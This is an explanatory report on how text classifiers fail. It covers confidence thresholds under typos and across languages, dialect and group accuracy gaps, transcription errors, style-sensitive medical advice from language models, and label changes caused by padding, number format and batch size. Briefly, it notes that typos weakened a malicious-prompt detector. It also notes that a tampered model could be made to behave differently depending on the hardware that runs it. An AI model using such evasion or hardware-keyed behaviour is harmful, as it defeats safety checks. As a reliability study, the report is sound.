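### Why a threshold chosen on clean text stops working

Companies often choose a threshold to meet a target, such as 95% accuracy on the messages that the software handles without a person. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 clean messages and its threshold accepts 900 of them. If the classifier mislabels 36 of those 900, its accuracy on them is 96%, one percentage point above the target.

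Customers then send the same messages with ordinary typos. If the classifier mislabels 18 more of the accepted messages and its confidence stays above the threshold on all of them, it makes 54 errors in 900. Accuracy falls to 94%, below the target, although only 18 customers in 1,000 got a worse answer. The original one-point margin above the target allowed for only nine extra errors.

The threshold would have worked if the typos had also lowered the classifier's confidence. If all 18 messages had scored below the threshold, employees would have read them, and accuracy on the remaining 882 would have been 95.9%. Accuracy falls below the target when too many of the new errors keep a high score, or when the threshold is so low that even doubtful answers pass.

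To measure how often this happens, Brom drew 1,000 random samples of clean requests, set a threshold on each sample to meet a 95% target, and applied the thresholds to other requests. On clean requests, essentially none of the thresholds for Jev or the fine-tuned Laya missed the target. With the mixture of errors at 10%, the share of thresholds that missed it was 15% in Portuguese and 75% in English for Jev, and 100% in Portuguese and 97% in English for the fine-tuned Laya.

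Low thresholds explain much of this. The fine-tuned Laya was more than 97% accurate on clean requests, so its thresholds could accept nearly all of them and still meet a 95% target. Once noise had lowered its overall accuracy to 93.9%, accuracy on the accepted requests was bound to miss the target too. A 99% target would require a higher threshold, which might stop more of the errors caused by noise, but this test covered only the 95% target.

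Thresholds can fail even when overall accuracy barely changes. On news headlines, typos lowered Jev's accuracy by only half a point, which could be chance, but a fifth of the thresholds chosen on clean headlines missed the 95% target. Thresholds can also fail when a company reuses them for another language. Jev's English thresholds met the target in only 8 of 51 other languages.

### What confidence is still good for

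Calibration and ranking are separate properties. If 60% of the shop's messages are about billing, a program that answers "billing" every time with confidence 0.60 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find its errors because they are all the same. An overconfident classifier's scores can all be too high but still help find errors, if they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

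The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence ranks answers no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. On clean requests, Brom found values between 0.80 and 0.96 for Jev and the versions of Laya. Confidence therefore helps identify which answers are more likely to be wrong, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is correct.

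Confidence is useful for deciding which answers employees should check first. Jev made 53 errors on the 1,000 clean Portuguese requests. If employees check the 100 answers with the lowest confidence, they find 32 of those errors, whereas 100 answers picked at random would contain about five. For the fine-tuned Laya, checking the 100 least confident answers finds 19 of 27 errors, compared with about three at random. The next 100 answers contain fewer errors, about one in six for Jev and one in 25 for Laya. Jev gave four of its wrong answers a probability of 1.00, so employees would reach those among the last.

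These figures are for clean text, and Brom does not report the AUROC under noise. David and colleagues added ordinary typing errors to the inputs of a detector for malicious prompts. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of malicious prompts caught at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1% fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A small drop in AUROC can therefore matter a lot for software that relies on a single cut-off.

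A company can have employees check the tenth of each day's messages with the lowest confidence scores, rather than every message below a fixed score. If typos lower all the scores, the cut-off moves down with them and the workload stays the same. The company still has to check some of the high-scoring messages, because the ranking alone does not show how many of them are misclassified.

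## Which users and ways of entering text meet more errors?

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still fail often for a small group of customers. Suppose 900 of the shop's 1,000 test messages come from customers who write in standard English and 100 from customers who write in a dialect. The shop is choosing between two classifiers.

| | Right on 900 standard messages | Right on 100 dialect messages | Overall accuracy |
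|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 855 (95%) | 95 (95%) | 95% |
| Classifier B | 873 (97%) | 77 (77%) | 95% |

The overall scores are equal, but B sends almost a quarter of the dialect messages to the wrong department. B's score on the dialect messages is also less precise because there are fewer of them. Its 95% margin of error is about one percentage point on the standard messages and eight on the dialect messages, so a test set large enough to estimate the overall score can be far too small to estimate the score for a small group.

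### Reviewers and comments with the lowest accuracy

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which accuracy falls for some groups or on new sources of data. The team trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the two that contain ordinary text.

The first task was to predict the star rating of Amazon reviews by people whose reviews were not in the training data. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but for the tenth of reviewers with the lowest accuracy it was 53.8% or less. Chance accounts for part of this spread. If the true accuracy were 71.9% for everyone and each person had 75 test reviews, the bottom tenth would still have an accuracy of about 65% or less. The rest could come from differences in how people rate products rather than from unusual language. For example, one reviewer gave five stars to "decent shoes" whose colour fades quickly, and a classifier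 that had learned how most people use the stars would probably predict fewer.

On the second dataset, the CivilComments collection of online comments described earlier, DistilBERT labelled 92.2% of comments correctly overall but 56.0% in the worst combination of label and identity. The identity is the one a comment mentions, which may not be the writer's, though people often mention their own, as in a test comment that begins "As a Christian".

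Koh and colleagues then tried three training methods designed to reduce such gaps. The most successful, Group DRO, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 70.0%. The other two reached about 66%, mainly because the team's versions trained on examples from the rare group more often. None of the three helped the worst-served Amazon reviewers, for whom accuracy stayed between 52% and 54%. Those reviewers were absent from the training data, whereas the groups in CivilComments were known during training. The generative classifier that Li and colleagues tested in 2025 scored 61.4% on the worst group of CivilComments, lower than Group DRO.

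These gaps are larger than those in a typical dataset, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They left out Yelp reviews, for example, because accuracy there did not fall noticeably on new users.

### Unfamiliar dialect and biased labels

A classifier can fail on a dialect because its training data contains too little of that dialect for it to recognise the words that matter, or because the people who labelled the data judged the dialect unfairly.

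Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators of several widely used datasets had marked tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets. Classifiers trained on those labels did the same. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in, so many of the original labels probably came from misreading the dialect.

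An ordinary test can't detect this kind of error, because the test labels contain the same bias. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 20 of 100 harmless dialect comments as toxic. A classifier that copies the annotators scores 100% on these comments even though it blocks 20 harmless ones, while a classifier that judges every comment correctly scores 80%. More training comments labelled by the same annotators would reinforce the bias. To find the bias, a developer needs new labels from people who know the dialect.

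Another check is to train on more data from the group with low accuracy, which should raise accuracy if the problem is a lack of examples. Koh and colleagues ran this check outside text classification, using records of police stops in New York to predict whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon. Training separate models for the racial groups and locations with the lowest accuracy did not reduce the accuracy gaps, so they suspect that the records for those groups were noisier.

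Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025), in *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, measured the effect of unfamiliar language almost in isolation. They trained four text encoders to sort voice-assistant requests into ten intents, using about 2,500 requests in standard German, and tested them on other German requests and their Bavarian translations. Average accuracy was 93.1% in German and 59.7% in Bavarian. Spelling probably explains much of the gap. Bavarian has no standard spelling, and a phrase such as "Erinnere mich" ("remind me") becomes "Erinner mi", which a tokenizer may cut into unfamiliar pieces. Biased labels can't explain the gap, because the translations kept the labels of the German requests. On a second test set, the only encoder whose general training text had included Bavarian scored 65.0% on the dialect, and the other three scored 54.4% to 59.0%.

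Dialect also affects recent language models, although the best current evidence concerns email assistants rather than classifiers. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, used a program to rewrite requests with grammatical features of Indian, Singapore, Nigerian and Black South African English. On questions about an email archive, GPT-5.6 Terra answered 92.8% of the original requests correctly, and its accuracy fell by 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points on the rewritten ones, depending on the variety. Most of the drop remained when the search step had found the right email, so the model was probably misreading the request.

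On a test that required the assistant to operate other software, its 52.7% success rate fell by 14.7 percentage points with Indian English and 8.7 with Singapore English. The other two varieties caused no statistically clear loss. The test had only 50 conversations, and the team did not correct for multiple comparisons. The program applied the dialect features at full density, and real speakers probably use fewer of them in any one message.

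### Speech and transcripts

People mostly speak dialects rather than write them, so Blaschke and colleagues also tested spoken requests. A speaker of German and Bavarian recorded the second test set in both. The team then compared a text classifier given the written request, the same classifier given an automatic transcript, and a speech classifier that works directly from the sound. The transcripts in the table come from the largest and smallest versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The speech classifiers use the encoders of the same two models, fine-tuned on spoken German requests.

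| System | German | Bavarian |
|---|---|---|
| Written text, average of four text classifiers | 81.8% | 58.8% |
| Transcript from the largest Whisper, same classifiers | 80.8% | 61.4% |
| Transcript from the smallest Whisper, same classifiers | 69.5% | 41.9% |
| Sound only, largest Whisper | 82.7% | 72.5% |
| Sound only, smallest Whisper | 59.6% | 47.6% |

Written text worked best for standard German, where the best text classifier scored 85.9%, but classifying the sound directly worked best for Bavarian. The largest Whisper encoder is about twice the size of the largest text encoder, which could explain part of its lead. But a smaller Whisper encoder still scored 69.2% on spoken Bavarian, while the three smaller text encoders, which are about the same size, scored between 54.4% and 65.0% on written Bavarian. One person read all the sentences, so the test does not measure how much accuracy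 varies between voices.

The same experiment shows how transcription errors affect intent classification. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct text. On the first German test set, the best transcripts had a word error rate of 11.8%, and the classifiers' accuracy was 0.9 points lower on them than on the written requests. The worst transcripts had a word error rate of 39.2%, and accuracy was 13.3 points lower. Classifiers tolerate so many errors partly because the words that indicate the intent often survive. Blaschke and colleagues read a sample of German and Bavarian transcripts and found these words often intact even in sentences that no longer made sense.

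For dialects, the word error rate depends heavily on which spelling counts as correct. In one experiment, the largest Whisper model's transcripts of Swiss German sentences had an error rate of 75.0% when compared with the same sentences written in dialect, but 24.1% when compared with standard German, because Whisper tends to write standard German even when the speech is in dialect. This helped the topic classifiers, whose accuracy averaged 43.7% on written Swiss German, 52.7% on the transcripts and 54.0% on written standard German. Accuracy fell to 32.1% on transcripts from another system, which spells words more closely to how they sound. A company that serves dialect speakers should therefore choose a transcription system by the accuracy of the final labels rather than by word error rate alone.

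Transcription errors can also shift mistakes from one group to another without changing overall accuracy. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) describes a classifier that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in transcripts of speech. It was 88% accurate with both manual transcripts and automatic ones, which had a word error rate of 33.9%. But with the automatic transcripts, eight of the 48 people received a different label, and the classifier wrongly flagged more of the healthy people.

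A vendor's average error rate is a poor predictor of how many transcription errors a particular user will meet. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) reports that quality varies widely across vendors, speakers and languages, and that live transcription produces significantly more errors than transcription of finished recordings. It also casts doubt on the confidence scores these services attach to each word, so software can't rely on them to find the errors.

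### A threshold chosen in English

A company that expands to another country may keep the confidence threshold it chose at home. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom tested whether such thresholds still work, using the commercial model Jev on the same requests in 52 locales (a locale is a language as used in one country). Thresholds chosen in English for 95% accuracy among the accepted answers reliably met that target in only 8 of the other 51 locales. In each of the remaining 43, between 31% and 100% of the thresholds fell short.

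Jev's calibration error hardly changed across locales. It was 0.016 in English and between 0.009 and 0.030 in the others. However, a classifier can stay well calibrated and still miss the target.

| Confidence | Share correct | English messages | Messages in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 98% | 900 | 600 |
| 0.78 | 78% | 100 | 400 |
| All messages | | 96% correct | 90% correct |

The calibration error is zero in both languages because confidence equals accuracy in each row. The second language has more messages that are hard to classify, and the classifier's confidence in them is lower. A threshold of 0.70 accepts every message, with 96% accuracy in English and 90% in the second language. A threshold of 0.90 would give 98% in both, but a developer who looked only at the English results would have no reason to set it so high.

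Jev's English thresholds had the same weakness as the 0.70 threshold in the example. They accepted more than 99% of the English requests, and accuracy on these was 96.2%, only 1.2 points above the target. The thresholds still met the target in every locale where Jev's accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower than in English, and missed it wherever accuracy was at least 1.2 points lower. The largest drop was 9.4 points, and the worst results were in Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh.

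If calibration carries over, a company could use the average confidence to estimate accuracy without labelling messages in the new language. In the example, the company would see the problem from the average confidence of 0.90. For Jev, however, this estimate could be wrong by up to three percentage points, more than twice the margin that decides whether the threshold holds.

The open model Laya varied much more between languages. As released, it was 1.4 to 47.2 points less accurate in other locales than in English, with a median gap of 20.7 points in locales that don't use the Latin script and 12.4 in those that do. Fine-tuning it on Portuguese requests raised its accuracy in every locale by at least 14.9 points, but it was still 40.2 points less accurate in Amharic than in English. After fine-tuning, its English thresholds held in six other locales, up from one.

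Brom also set new thresholds for Laya using 1,000 labelled requests in each locale. The usual method accepts as many answers as possible while meeting the target on those requests. With it, the released model met the target on other requests in only 3 of 51 locales. With a stricter method, which allows for chance, it did so in 35. But in the median locale, the stricter thresholds accepted only 45 requests in 1,000, so people would have to handle the rest. Local calibration may mainly show that a classifier should not act alone in its weakest languages.

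### Tone and spacing in requests and patient messages

Users can also get worse results because of how they phrase a request. In the email experiments, Chen and colleagues found that indirect requests, such as a hint or a stated need, lowered the assistant's success rate by 22.4 points on the 50 software conversations. Formal wording lowered it by 13.9 points. The assistant mostly left out required actions rather than taking wrong ones, so these users might not notice the missing work.

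In medicine, a changed answer can mean that a patient doesn't see a doctor. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patient messages in nine ways that should not affect treatment. The messages came from synthetic cancer cases, with patient summaries written by GPT-4, and from requests for medical advice posted on Reddit. Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, answered the original and edited messages. The smaller Llama model then extracted three yes-or-no recommendations from each answer: manage the problem at home, visit a clinic, and get a test or other resource.

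The models' answers are somewhat random, so their advice can change even when the message does not. The team measured how often the advice changed between repeated runs on the original message and subtracted that rate. The table gives the results for managing at home, in percentage points above that rate. The last column covers only the messages for which doctors' recommendations were available.

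| Edit | Any change in advice | Change towards home care | Wrong change towards home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Hedging words such as "maybe" | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Exclamations and words such as "really" | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

Typos changed the advice about as often as extra spaces did, but did not clearly shift it towards home care. Expressive language had the largest effect on all three measures. The university's summary, MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage. In the paper, that figure covers changes in either direction, so the summary overstates how many patients the models newly advised to stay at home.

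The effects also differed between women and men. For most edits, advice about visiting a clinic changed more often for women, and wrong advice not to go was also more common for women. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men under several edits, but wrong changes towards home care were more common for women. When extra spaces were inserted, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Even after removing all mention of gender, Gourabathina and colleagues found gaps between patients the models predicted to be women and those predicted to be men.

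A language model rewrote the messages to add hedging or expressive words. The hedging may have changed what a doctor should recommend, because a patient who "maybe" has chest pain may sound less ill. A change in meaning doesn't explain the effect of the expressive words, because "really" makes a symptom sound worse, yet the advice moved towards less care. It also doesn't explain the effect of extra spaces or lower case, which leave every word unchanged.

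*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with human readers, had 36 medical students answer the same three questions. It concludes that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. This conclusion is based on mutual information, which measures how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the edited one. But mutual information is also low when a reader or model gives nearly the same answer to every message, and the models almost never recommended home care. A model that answers "no" 98% of the time can't score above 0.10 even if no edit ever changes its answer, while a reader who answers "yes" 40% of the time could score up to 0.67. The models' low scores on the home-care question may therefore partly reflect how rarely they answered "yes". Ordinary disagreement lowered the students' scores too, because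 different students read the original and edited versions. A fairer comparison would count changed answers and adjust for how often each reader or model disagrees with itself on an unedited message.

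## Does the same text get the same answer on different machines?

The same message can get different scores from the same trained classifier on two machines, or on one machine at different times of day. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different chips and workloads make them round at different points. The software that prepares messages for the classifier can also convert the same text into different inputs. For most classifiers, these differences are too small to change the label, but there are exceptions, and even a small change in confidence can change what happens to the message.

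### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

A computer stores each number with a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 1.0, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in bf16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. The next number bf16 can store after 1.0 is about 1.0078, so the computer rounds any sum between those two to the nearer one.

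(1.0 + 0.0016) + 0.0027 → 1.0 + 0.0027 → 1.0

1.0 + (0.0016 + 0.0027) → 1.0 + 0.0043 → 1.0078

In the first line, neither small number is large enough to change the total on its own, so rounding removes each one. In the second, the sum of the two small numbers is just over half the gap, so the total rounds up.

A more precise format makes such differences smaller and rarer. In fp32, the 32-bit format, both orders give the same total for these three numbers. But with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the two totals differ in the last digits even in fp32.

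| Format | Total bits | Bits for the digits after the point | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 32 | 23 | 1.00000012 |
| fp16 | 16 | 10 | 1.00098 |
| bf16 | 16 | 7 | 1.0078 |

Both fp16 and bf16 store each number in 16 bits, but bf16 uses more of those bits to cover a wider range of values, which leaves fewer for precision.

Quantization saves more memory by storing each number as a small whole number multiplied by a shared scale. 8-bit whole numbers run from about −127 to 127. If the scale is 0.05, the computer divides 0.46 by 0.05, gets 9.2, stores 9 and later reads it back as 0.45.

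### Why machines add in different orders

BERT's classification head adds 768 products to compute one logit, and the layers below it compute many similar sums. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most large neural networks, splits each sum into parts, computes the parts at the same time, and then adds the results.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) traced what determines the split. The chip determines part of it. On Nvidia's A100, the smallest unit adds eight products to a running total in one step, and other GPU generations group the products differently. Software determines the rest, because it selects a calculation routine to suit the size of the tables it multiplies. A batch of 32 messages makes a larger table than a single message, so the software may use another routine, which adds the same products in a different order. GPU generations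 also differ in how they approximate functions such as the exponential.

These differences are rarely random. When Cankaya ran a language model repeatedly with the same GPU model, software, number format and batch size, the results were identical to the last bit, even on separate A100 cards at two cloud providers. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates every rounding step. Without using a GPU, it reproduced the internal values that a small language model produces on four Nvidia GPU models. The only random results came from certain routines for integer-compressed models, which add partial sums in whatever order they finish.

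A company can therefore usually reproduce a disputed answer exactly if it has recorded how the model ran. Cankaya lists what to record, including the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among GPUs, and the batch size.

### A test of 180 classifiers

In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, a paper from October 2026, Kasa and colleagues measured how often such differences change a classifier's label. They trained 180 classifiers, covering four designs, three sizes, five public datasets and three random seeds. The designs were:

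- BERT with a classification head
- BERT filling in the label as a missing word
- GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, predicting the label as the next word
- GPT-2 as a generative classifier, which scores the whole text under each label.

The team left out 22 models that did little better than guessing, because a model that gives every text the same label is perfectly stable but useless. It then changed one serving condition at a time. Repeating a run unchanged gave identical logits, so the differences must come from the changed condition.

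One of these conditions was padding. A server usually processes a batch of messages as a grid with one row per message, and it fills the shorter rows with dummy tokens, called padding. Some servers pad every message to a fixed length, and others only to the length of the longest message in the batch. The table shows the share of labels that changed.

| What changed | Average | Median comparison | Worst comparison |
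|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, from fixed to variable length | 10.3% | 0% | 67.1% |
| Number format, from fp32 to bf16 | 1.6% | 0.25% | 40.4% |
| GPU with fp32 to ordinary processor with 8-bit integers | 1.5% | 0.44% | 38.6% |
| Batch size | 0.02% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Order of the test messages | almost 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Row of the message within its batch | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages come from designed experiments rather than real service traffic, and a few badly affected models account for much of their size. Three workshops at the NeurIPS 2026 conference accepted the paper, and workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference. The team trained the 180 models from scratch on their tasks, whereas most companies fine-tune a pretrained model. The team used one GPU, one server processor and two phones, and did not test the specialised serving software that many companies use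 for large models.

### Padding changed labels only in the GPT-2 designs

Padding changed 20.1% of labels for the two GPT-2 designs and none in 176,778 comparisons for the two BERT designs, so the average of 10% describes neither group.

The cause is the way the network numbers its tokens. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token based on its position, and in these experiments the padding was to the left of the text. Suppose the customer's message about two payments has ten tokens. If the server pads it to 16 tokens, the real ones are at positions 6 to 15 (counting from 0). If it pads to 64, they are at positions 54 to 63. The network ignores the dummy tokens in both cases, but it adds different vectors to the real ones, which changes the input it processes. BERT's padding was on the right, so the real tokens kept the same positions at any padded length.

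Kasa and colleagues confirmed this by training GPT-2 models that count positions from the first real token. Padding then changed none of 25,986 labels. When the team made the same models include the padding in the count, 5,769 labels changed.

Padding to the left is harmless in networks that use only the distance between tokens. Qwen3, a much newer text-generating model, works this way, and its labels did not change in 29,463 comparisons. The labels from ModernBERT, a recent encoder, did not change either. Pretraining does not remove the problem. Public pretrained GPT-2 models did worse than those trained from scratch, with 40% of labels changed. A company that uses a current model will probably not encounter this fault.

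Where padding does change predictions, it can change even confident ones. It changed 363 of about 121,000 predictions with a logit margin of at least 4, which with two labels means a confidence of at least 0.98. Using a different number format, or moving from a GPU to a quantized processor, changed none in 3.65 million comparisons with margins that wide. Rounding slightly disturbs the calculation on the same input, whereas this kind of padding gives the model a different input.

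A programming mistake can produce similar symptoms. If the classification head reads the last column of the table instead of the last real token, it may read padding. Correcting the position numbers does not fix this, so developers need to check for both.

### Batch size matters mainly in coarse formats

In fp32, changing the batch size altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons, and every probability moved by less than 0.00001. In bf16, the same change shifted the probabilities for one text by 56.7 percentage points. Such large shifts were unusual, and most label changes occurred when the two leading labels had similar scores. The label changed in 30.6% of cases where those scores were less than 0.01 apart, compared with 0.18% where they were at least 0.25 apart.

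The number of bits a format uses for precision matters more than its total number of bits. In a smaller test on the generative GPT-2 design, moving from fp32 to bf16 changed 2 of 192 labels, and moving to fp16 changed none. Those counts are too small to separate the two formats, but the scores differed clearly. The largest change in a logit was 0.564 with bf16 and 0.064 with fp16, a ratio of about nine. This is close to the expected ratio, because the three extra bits of precision in fp16 make its rounding steps eight times finer. BERT kept all 192 labels in both formats.

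In the generative design, small errors can add up over the length of a text. To measure this, Kasa and colleagues cut the same 256 film reviews to different lengths and compared batch sizes of 1 and 32 in bf16. The largest logit change rose from 0.41 at 32 tokens to 1.53 at 256 tokens, and the number of changed labels rose from two to seven.

Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, found no changes in a simpler test. He multiplied random numbers by random weights, once alone and once in a batch of 16, and the same one of the 1,024 results was largest both times in all 10,000 trials, in both 16-bit formats. If the rounding errors had been independent, the largest result should have changed in about 1.4% of the bf16 trials. The errors were correlated, which may explain why it didn't. But a single multiplication of random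 numbers is weak evidence about a trained classifier with twelve layers, where errors from one layer feed into the next.

### When can a label change?

Kasa and colleagues prove a rule that connects the size of a shift in the probabilities to the risk for the label. They measure the shift by the total variation, which is half the sum of the changes in all the probabilities, ignoring their signs:

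TV = ½ × (|change in p_1| + … + |change in p_K|)

A label cannot change if the margin between the two highest probabilities is greater than twice the total variation (TV). No single probability can move by more than the TV, so in the worst case the highest falls by that much and the second highest rises by that much, which narrows the margin by 2 × TV.

Suppose a classifier gives two labels probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, a margin of 0.04. The table shows what happens on another machine.

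| Shift | New probabilities | TV | 2 × TV | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 towards the second label | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.02 | the rule guarantees no change |
| 0.03 towards the second label | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.06 | changes |
| 0.03 towards the first label | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.06 | does not change, but the rule cannot guarantee it |

The rule can guarantee that a label won't change, but not that it will. When the margin is smaller than 2 × TV, the outcome depends on which labels gain or lose probability. In one set of bf16 comparisons, the rule flagged all 375 labels that changed, as it must, but only 56.5% of the labels it flagged had changed.

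The rule is harder to apply in advance than to check afterwards, because a company has to know how far the probabilities could shift on the other machine. It can measure the shift on a sample of messages, but the probabilities for the next message may shift further than any in the sample. The rule also applies to padding, but incorrect position numbers can shift the probabilities by more than most margins.

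Typos probably make these flips more common, although the experiments used only clean test sets. In the shop example, typing "paymnets" reduced the logit margin from 1.5 to 0.5. A rounding error that lowers the leading logit by 0.3 and raises its rival by 0.3 would change the label of the misspelt message but not that of the original.

### Same label, different action

Software often acts on the confidence as well as the label, but the margin rule covers only the label. Suppose the shop processes a refund request automatically when the classifier's confidence is at least 0.90. On the old server, a request gets 0.91 for "billing" and 0.09 for the only other label. On the new server, it gets 0.88 and 0.12. The margin was 0.82 and the total variation is 0.03, so the rule guarantees that the label stays the same. But the confidence is now below 0.90, so the request has to wait for an employee.

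The action is safe only if the confidence differs from the threshold by more than the total variation. Here the difference was only 0.01.

Kasa and colleagues set thresholds using scores from one serving condition and applied them under another. Moving from fp32 to bf16 changed whether the score passed the threshold in 3.1% of cases, and changing the padding did so in 18.5%. Rankings were even less stable. When software picked the 1% of texts with the highest score for a label, moving to bf16 replaced 12.7% of its picks. A company that checks only whether labels match after changing servers would miss most of these differences.

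### Other customers' messages can affect the result

A message shares its batch with whatever else arrives at the same moment. In fp32 and bf16, changing the content of those other messages left its scores identical to the last bit as long as the padded length stayed the same, because no step of the calculation mixes one row of the batch with another.

In some 8-bit systems, one message can change the values computed for another in the same batch, because the system computes a new scale for each batch from its largest value. If the largest value is 6.35, dividing it by 127 gives a scale of 0.05, and a value of 0.46 from one customer's message rounds to 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. If another customer's message brings a value of 12.7 into the batch, the scale doubles to 0.10, and the same 0.46 rounds to 5 × 0.10 = 0.50.

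With such a system, replacing the neighbouring messages changed 2.1% of the generative GPT-2 classifier's labels in batches of eight and 3.6% in batches of 256. BERT was almost unaffected, with at most one change in 192. An engineer who reruns a complaint on its own may be unable to reproduce the error, because the messages that caused it are no longer in the batch.

### Changing only the device

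A company that moves a classifier from a GPU to a cheaper ordinary processor often quantizes it at the same time. Kasa and colleagues report that making both changes altered about 0.3% of labels for BERT with a classification head, about 2% for each of the two middle designs, and about 5.6% for the generative GPT-2. These rates are too high to average to the overall 1.5% in the table above, so the two sets of results probably cover different selections of models.

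The team also tested the two parts of the move separately. First, they changed only the device, from an Nvidia L40S GPU to an AMD server processor, and used fp32 on both. No labels changed in 128 comparisons for BERT or in 128 for the generative GPT-2. Zero changes in 128 comparisons can't rule out a true rate of one or two percent. The logits are better evidence, since none moved by more than 0.0018. A shift that small can change a label only if the two highest logits are less than 0.004 apart.

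Switching to 8-bit integers without changing the device shifted GPT-2's logits by up to 0.585, over 300 times as much, but changed only one GPT-2 label in 128 on the processor and one in 192 on the GPU. These tests suggest that the number format was the main cause of the changes seen when the device and format were switched together, although they used fewer models than the main experiment. They don't show whether quantized models are also less reliable on altered text.

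Kasa and colleagues tested only one GPU model, but Cankaya compared several and found that they gave slightly different results for the same language model. Ranked roughly from largest effect to smallest, the factors were the number format, the software routine for attention (the step in which each token's vector takes in information from the others), the GPU model, and others such as batch size. Moving between two major versions of Nvidia's calculation library also changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while a minor update changed nothing. Cankaya measured internal values and token probabilities, not labels, so it is still unknown how many labels change between GPU generations. Someone who tampers with a model could also exploit such differences by making its answers depend on the hardware that runs it.

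Kasa and colleagues tested a BERT film-review classifier on a Samsung Galaxy S25 and a Google Pixel 8a. On each phone, they ran 64 texts and varied the neighbouring texts, the row and the order, and in fp32 also the batch size. No label changed. In the 8-bit version that computes its scale from the batch, changing the neighbours moved the probabilities of all 64 texts by less than 0.006, which still pushed one text across a threshold when the Galaxy ran part of the model on its accelerator chip. The team compared each phone only with itself, so the results do not show whether the two phones give the same text the same score.

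Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) compared phones with one another in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*. They ran one image classifier on five phones and counted the images that at least one phone labelled correctly and at least one labelled wrongly. When the phones received identical JPEG files, this happened for 0.64% of the images. The phones split into a group of three and a group of two. Phones within each group agreed exactly, but the two groups had decoded the files into slightly different pixels. With PNG files, which store the exact pixels, all five phones agreed. The team therefore suspected the decoding software rather than the processors.

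In a separate experiment, five phones each photographed the same pictures on a screen, and the share rose to between 14% and 17%. The phones' cameras and image processing had altered the input before it reached the classifier. The phones are now old and the results are for images, but as in the text results, differences in the input caused far more disagreement than differences between processors. A similar problem could arise for text if two phones clean a message differently or split it into different tokens.

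### Larger differences in generated text

Rounding can have much larger effects when a model writes a long answer than when a classifier scores a text once. A text generator adds each word it chooses to its own input, so one changed word can alter everything that follows.

Yuan and colleagues give an example. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% as the next word and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The total variation between the two runs, calculated from the five leading words, is about 0.031. Twice that is just above the original margin of 0.058, so the change is consistent with the margin rule.

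Researchers ran four language models in 12 setups each, combining two GPU models, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always output the most probable next word, so their answers should not have varied. But for one 7-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups in bf16, a 16-bit number format, so the best and worst setups differed by at least 17 points. In fp32, a 32-bit format, accuracy did not vary. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in bf16 was about one point, so much of the 9.15 comes from the small number of problems.

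Individual answers varied far more than the average score. On the 500 problems, over 90% of the model's bf16 answers differed at some point between setups, compared with 2.2% in fp32. Kasa and colleagues saw the same process in a small bf16 test with three prompts. Changing the batch size altered the text within the first 14 tokens, and at least 91 of the 128 tokens differed.

A classifier with a classification head does not have this problem, but a language model that writes out its reasoning before naming a label may. Ganesh and colleagues used DeepSeek models of this kind to sort voice-assistant requests. None of these experiments measured how often the final label changes when a model writes out its reasoning first.

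### Remedies and their measured costs

Each cause needs its own remedy. Kasa and colleagues measured these results in their test setup, and results in a commercial system may differ.

| Cause | Remedy | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position numbers that include padding | count from the first real token | no changed labels in 25,986 comparisons | none in speed: 2.0 to 2.5 times as many messages processed in the same time |
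| Order of addition depends on batch size | routines that always add in the same order | identical scores for all 64 texts | 1.3 to 1.5 times the processing time for large batches, little for single messages |
| 8-bit scale depends on the batch | a scale fixed in advance | identical scores whatever the neighbouring messages | no separate cost reported |
| Close calls in bf16 | repeat them in fp32, one message at a time | found all 44 changed labels | 22% of messages processed twice |

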